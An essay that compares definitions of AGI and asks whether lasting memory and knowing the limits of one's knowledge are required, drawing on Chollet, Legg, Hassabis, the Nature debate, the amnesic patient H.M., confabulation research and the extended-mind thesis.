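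In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He distinguishes this from skill, which is how well the system does a task. A chess program can beat every living player and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet compares the skill a system gains with its prior knowledge and the experience it needed, and he gives more credit when the test differs more from the practice. In his formal account, a system first builds a program for a task and then runs it on new situations. The program must last from the first stage to the second, but ten minutes could be enough. He treats knowledge of facts as a head start that the measure has to correct for.

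In an interview covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI would cover the full range of human cognitive abilities, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. To test for AGI, he would first give the system a suite of typical human tasks. Teams with full access to the system would then spend months looking for a task on which it does worse than people. If they can't find one, he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the system is an AGI "for all practical purposes".

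A model with fixed weights and no notes would fail that search on the first day. A tester could show this by telling it a colleague's name, then asking for the name in a new session. Legg seems to agree that this matters, since Video Highlight's *The arrival of AGI*, a summary of one of his interviews, lists continual learning among current systems' weaknesses.

Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, sets a higher standard. The launch essay of the new DeepMind Institute, which he directs with Legg and James Manyika, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes Hassabis's "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

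The table applies the four definitions to memory and factual error. Apart from the first row, the entries are inferences, because the definitions don't settle these points explicitly.

| Definition of AGI or intelligence | Lasting memory | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| *A Definition of AGI*: the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult | Required, for a tenth of the score | Must be rare, for 4 points in 100 |
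| Chollet: efficient acquisition of new skills | Needed only until the system uses the skill | Matter only if they get in the way of learning |
| Legg's minimal AGI: what most people can typically do | Required, since most people remember last week | No worse than ordinary people's |
| Hassabis: all the abilities of the human brain | Required, for work that may take years | Must know the limits of its knowledge as well as people do |

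Whether a model without lasting memory counts as AGI can depend on whether the definition requires most cognitive abilities or all of them. *From AGI to ASI*, a DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, puts AGI at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, according to Wallstreetcn's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*. A model could fail every test of lasting memory and still meet that standard, provided such tests are a minority. The launch essay, of which Legg is also an author, requires all the brain's capabilities, so a model with one serious gap would fail.

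Memory is hardly the issue under Chollet's definition. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, although ARC Prize warns against taking a high score as proof of AGI. But Chollet also counts what a system knew beforehand, and Astra was trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Someone who applies his measure strictly could therefore consider Astra much less intelligent than a child who learns the games just as quickly.

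### The case that AGI is already here

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that language models already have general intelligence. Older AI systems each did one job. MYCIN diagnosed bacterial infections, and Deep Blue played chess. Language models can discuss almost any topic, switch between dozens of languages, work with pictures as well as text, and do tasks that nobody trained them for. The two authors particularly emphasized this last ability, because a model that can learn a task from its description can in principle attempt anything that people can describe.

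In "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig admit that models invent citations and court cases. They argue that fixing every flaw, including those people share, would mean building a superintelligence, which is a different project. They don't discuss memory between sessions, but their main analogy is to ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, finished in 1945. Later machines far exceeded its "speed, memory, reliability and ease of use". The comparison suggests that better memory and reliability would improve a machine that is already general.

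ENIAC's working memory held only 20 ten-digit numbers. A general-purpose computer can run any program only if it has enough memory, and most programs people use today would not have fitted in ENIAC, no matter how long it ran. It was general in design but could finish only small jobs, and the same can fairly be said of a language model without notes.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject the prescriptive criticism that an AGI must pass a test and also be built in a particular way, such as with explicit symbols. They argue that passing the test should be enough. By the same rule, nobody should insist that a model keep its memories in its weights. But the rule does allow a test of whether the model can tell you next week what you told it today, because that concerns what it can do.

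Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, reached a similar conclusion in *Nature* in 2026. According to Johnson's account for the university, they argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either. It also doesn't require superhuman ability, or a human-like design, since the human brain is only one kind of cognitive architecture. They then assess models as one might assess a person, using increasingly demanding evidence: ordinary conversation, then expert work such as winning olympiad medals, then revolutionary discoveries. In their view, the best models had already reached the first two levels, and few people ever reach the third.

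The four argue that an ability can't be a requirement for machine intelligence if we would still call a person intelligent without it. By this rule, a machine doesn't need a working body, because Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Hallucination doesn't disqualify a model either, because people have false memories. Instant learning isn't required, because people can't do it.

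We still call someone intelligent if they lack mobility, a good memory, or sound judgement about what they know, because they have the other abilities. That is a good reason not to require any one of these for intelligence, but it doesn't follow that a machine could lack all three and still be intelligent.

### The replies

In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) answered the earlier essay by comparing it with other premature announcements. He cited Marvin Minsky's supposed belief in the 1960s that one summer would be enough to solve computer vision. The comparison is a reason for caution, but failed predictions about vision are little evidence about whether a system can forget things and still be intelligent.

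In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a more substantial reply to Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, whom they accuse of changing the definition of general intelligence. They say that researchers originally wanted flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that test scores measure something narrower. They add that current models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work.

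Their second argument is that behaviour can mislead. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds could do it with new photographs, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason abstractly. This argument is in tension with *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-authored and which defines general intelligence entirely by what a system can do on tests.

Some of the reply is also dated. It dismisses AI proofs of Erdős problems as fast recombination of known techniques, which is harder to say of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026. The complaint about long tasks has held up better.

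Tech Policy Press' *The illusion of AGI or what language models can do without thought* attacks functionalism, the assumption behind the *Nature* article that anything that consistently behaves intelligently is intelligent. It argues that language models produce the signs of thought without thinking. This dispute is old and serious, but it has little bearing on memory, because functionalists and their opponents can agree that a model has forgotten someone's name.

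### A man who could reason but not remember

Psychologists spent half a century studying a person with almost exactly this gap. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed part of each temporal lobe, including much of the hippocampus, from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy. Molaison, known in the scientific literature as H.M. until his death in 2008, had far fewer seizures after the operation, but he could form almost no new lasting memories.

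Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described the case in *Loss of Recent Memory after Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957). When Milner tested H.M. in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27. He had just been talking to another doctor but denied that anyone had spoken to him. At home he did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without getting better at them. But his IQ was 112, up from 104 before the operation, and Milner found no loss of reasoning or abstract thought. He scored 67 on a memory scale, where the average is also 100.

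On another occasion Milner gave him the number 584 to remember. Fifteen minutes later he still remembered it and explained his method: the digits add up to 17, subtracting 8 leaves 9, and 9 divides into 5 and 4. A minute or so later, after turning to something else, he had forgotten both the number and the method. A language model likewise loses its step-by-step reasoning when its context window is cleared.

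If H.M. still had general intelligence, then general intelligence doesn't require the ability to form new lasting memories. Most people would say he did have it. By the standard of the ten-ability battery he didn't, because with no points for memory storage he could have scored at most 90. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe such a gap in a machine as a form of "amnesia" that would severely limit it. H.M. was severely limited too, but the limit was on what he could do with his intelligence.

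His IQ is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Wechsler test doesn't require anyone to remember anything for more than a few minutes. Psychologists measured lasting memory on a different scale, so his IQ score could hardly have reflected his memory loss. His working life shows the loss more clearly. Milner, Suzanne Corkin and Hans-Lukas Teuber reported in 1968 that he spent his weekdays at a rehabilitation centre on monotonous jobs such as mounting cigarette lighters on display cards, and that he couldn't describe the place or the work. He could not hold an ordinary job despite his above-average IQ, and a model that does mathematics at gold-medal level may similarly be a poor employee.

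### Where the comparison with H.M. fails

H.M. kept most of what he had learned before the operation, except for some of the last years before it, much as a model keeps what it learned in training. His case can therefore show only that reasoning survives when new memories stop forming. He had 27 years of ordinary learning behind him, including jobs, mistakes and other people's reactions to them, whereas a model has learned about such things mostly from text.

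In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus was damaged early in life, in one case at birth. They couldn't reliably remember the events of the day, yet they had gone to mainstream schools, and their speech, reading and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range. So a person can grow up intelligent with very little memory of events. But these three could still learn facts and language and retain them, which a model with fixed weights can't do after training, except through notes.

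H.M. could also learn some skills. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days and kept most of his progress from one day to the next, though he didn't remember having done the task before. This kind of learning uses other parts of the brain, and a model with frozen weights has no equivalent.

Practice improved H.M.'s hand-eye coordination, but Yaoda Xu and Corkin could not replicate an early report that he had learned to solve the Tower of Hanoi when they retested him in 2001. Learning to solve a puzzle that requires a strategy seems to have depended on the kind of memory he had lost.

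H.M. could repeat about as many digits as most people, but he forgot them if he was distracted. A current model, by contrast, can keep several books in its context window while it works on something else. This difference is why a model can do a day's research and H.M. couldn't, and it makes him a poor guide to how far a system can get without lasting memory.

### People make things up too

Neurologists call it confabulation when a patient says something false without meaning to deceive, usually to fill a gap. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux reported an example in 1978, in a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain. The researchers showed a chicken claw to the half that controlled speech and a snow scene to the other half, and the patient pointed to pictures of a chicken and a shovel. When they asked him why, the half that controlled speech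 had not seen the snow, and he said without hesitation that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

Healthy people make milder errors of this kind. Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott (1995) read out lists of related words, such as bed, rest, awake, tired and dream, and asked people to write down the words they remembered. People wrote down a related word that was not on the list, such as "sleep", about 40% of the time in one experiment and 55% in another. The wrong word came to mind because it was closely associated with the right ones. This is probably the nearest thing in ordinary memory to a model's invented birthday or book title.

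These results support Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks on one point, which is that a definition of general intelligence meant to include people can't require never saying anything false. But it can require noticing gaps in one's own knowledge, as people usually do. Most adults asked when a stranger was born, for example, say they don't know.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that models lack this ability. In an experiment they describe, people and models judged how reliable news sources were. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while models gave firm verdicts, even when the material contained explicit signs of uncertainty. This is a fault in weighing evidence, and giving models more facts would not correct it. The fault doesn't seem permanent, since Google's latest models now rarely guess at obscure facts.

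Burnell and colleagues separate memory from metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. In their scheme, a model that doesn't know Adam Kalai's birthday has no unusual gap in memory, because almost nobody knows it. If the model gives a date anyway, that is a failure of metacognition. On this account, general intelligence would require knowing roughly where one's knowledge stops, but not knowing many facts.

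### Do notes and searches count?

Models can use notes and search, so the answer depends largely on whether these count as part of the system being tested. Hendrycks and his co-authors call them "capability contortions", meaning that a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. In their two examples, developers put months of material into a long context window because the model can't store it, and add web search because the model can't reliably recall what it knows. Using a long context window this way is expensive and, they argue, fails when a job needs weeks of accumulated context. Web search finds published facts but doesn't give the system a private, growing record of its own experience.

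Most of these complaints are about performance, so better tools could fix the problems, as Codex partly did by searching old records as files. The paper's suggestion for a proper memory is a module, such as a LoRA adapter, that keeps adjusting as the system gains experience. An adapter is also an add-on, so a set of notes can't be ruled out as memory for being one.

Burnell and colleagues would let a system keep its built-in tools, and point out that the human brain also consists of connected modules. They concede the objection that, on this approach, a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

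In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that some outside aids count as part of a person's mind. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and goes too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

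They name four features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind. An AI's notes have some of them.

The first condition is that Otto consults his notebook whenever it would be relevant. A harness that loads a short file at the start of every session meets this condition better than Otto does. A harness that searches a large store may not meet it, because it can fail to retrieve a note about the user's broken leg when the user asks about cycling to work.

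Otto can also get at the information easily. A standard memory search is almost instant, but Codex's search through files is slow, more like going to a filing cabinet.

The third feature is that Otto trusts what he reads without checking. Models often do this too, and make mistakes when a note is out of date or contains a planted error. But Inga also acts on false memories, and those still count as beliefs. A false note can therefore meet the condition, which is about whether the note works like a belief.

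Finally, Otto wrote the address down because he had accepted it as true. The AI case is weaker here, because a separate run of the model often writes the notes and may record false statements that the user never confirmed, as MemOS often did. Clark and Chalmers were unsure about this condition, since people can acquire beliefs without consciously accepting them.

A small, well-kept file could therefore be part of an AI system's memory, at least for facts. Web search, the other contortion, probably couldn't, and is closer to asking a librarian. Clark and Chalmers thought that most people's use of the internet would fail their conditions, but that certain files on a person's computer might pass.

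Other philosophers reject the argument. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that connecting something to a mind doesn't make it part of the mind. Robert Rupert notes that human memory has characteristic habits that a notebook lacks, such as old associations interfering with new ones. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, their argument shows only that Otto can know an address. No notebook would make him better at a skill such as driving, and Patel found that kind of learning missing when his tools failed to improve at editing transcripts.

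Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. A group of agents might hold memory collectively, as a company does through its records and staff. This differs noticeably from Agüera y Arcas's position in 2023, when he thought that single models already qualified as AGI.

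### Can reasoning and memory come apart?

All of this assumes that a system can have or lack memory without any change in its reasoning. Hendrycks and his co-authors score ten abilities separately but call them deeply interdependent. For example, working out what somebody else believes takes knowledge of the world as well as reasoning.

Chess shows how hard it can be to separate reasoning from memory. In a 1973 study, William Chase and Herbert Simon let players look at a position from a real game for five seconds and then rebuild it from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the beginner. The master had learned thousands of familiar arrangements, rather than having a better memory in general, and could see at a glance what a beginner would have to work out. Much of what looks like quick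 thinking in an expert is stored experience, and this may include an editor's sense that a chart is too crowded.

Before he founded DeepMind, Hassabis studied this question with Eleanor Maguire and colleagues. In 2007 they asked five people with damage to the hippocampus to imagine new scenes, such as lying on a beach. Most gave sparse and disconnected descriptions. The result suggests that the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories, also helps them picture things that haven't happened. That ability would matter for planning. The evidence is mixed, though, because Larry Squire and colleagues (2010) found no such problem in another group of patients.

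How much memory a language model needs to reason well seems to depend on how long the problem takes. GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3 far worse when its harness discarded its earlier reasoning, so reasoning well requires remembering one's own thoughts for at least a few minutes. A proof that can be finished in one session needs no longer-lasting memory. Over months, a system also has to retain what it has learned about which approaches are promising, which is harder to write down than the approaches themselves.

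While working on general relativity in the winter of 1912 to 1913, Einstein wrote down equations close to the ones he finally published. He rejected them, spent more than two years on a different theory, and returned to the earlier approach in November 1915. Historians still disagree about his exact reasons. His notebook preserved the equations, but he went back to them because of what he had learned since. A system working only from that notebook would have had to relearn those things.
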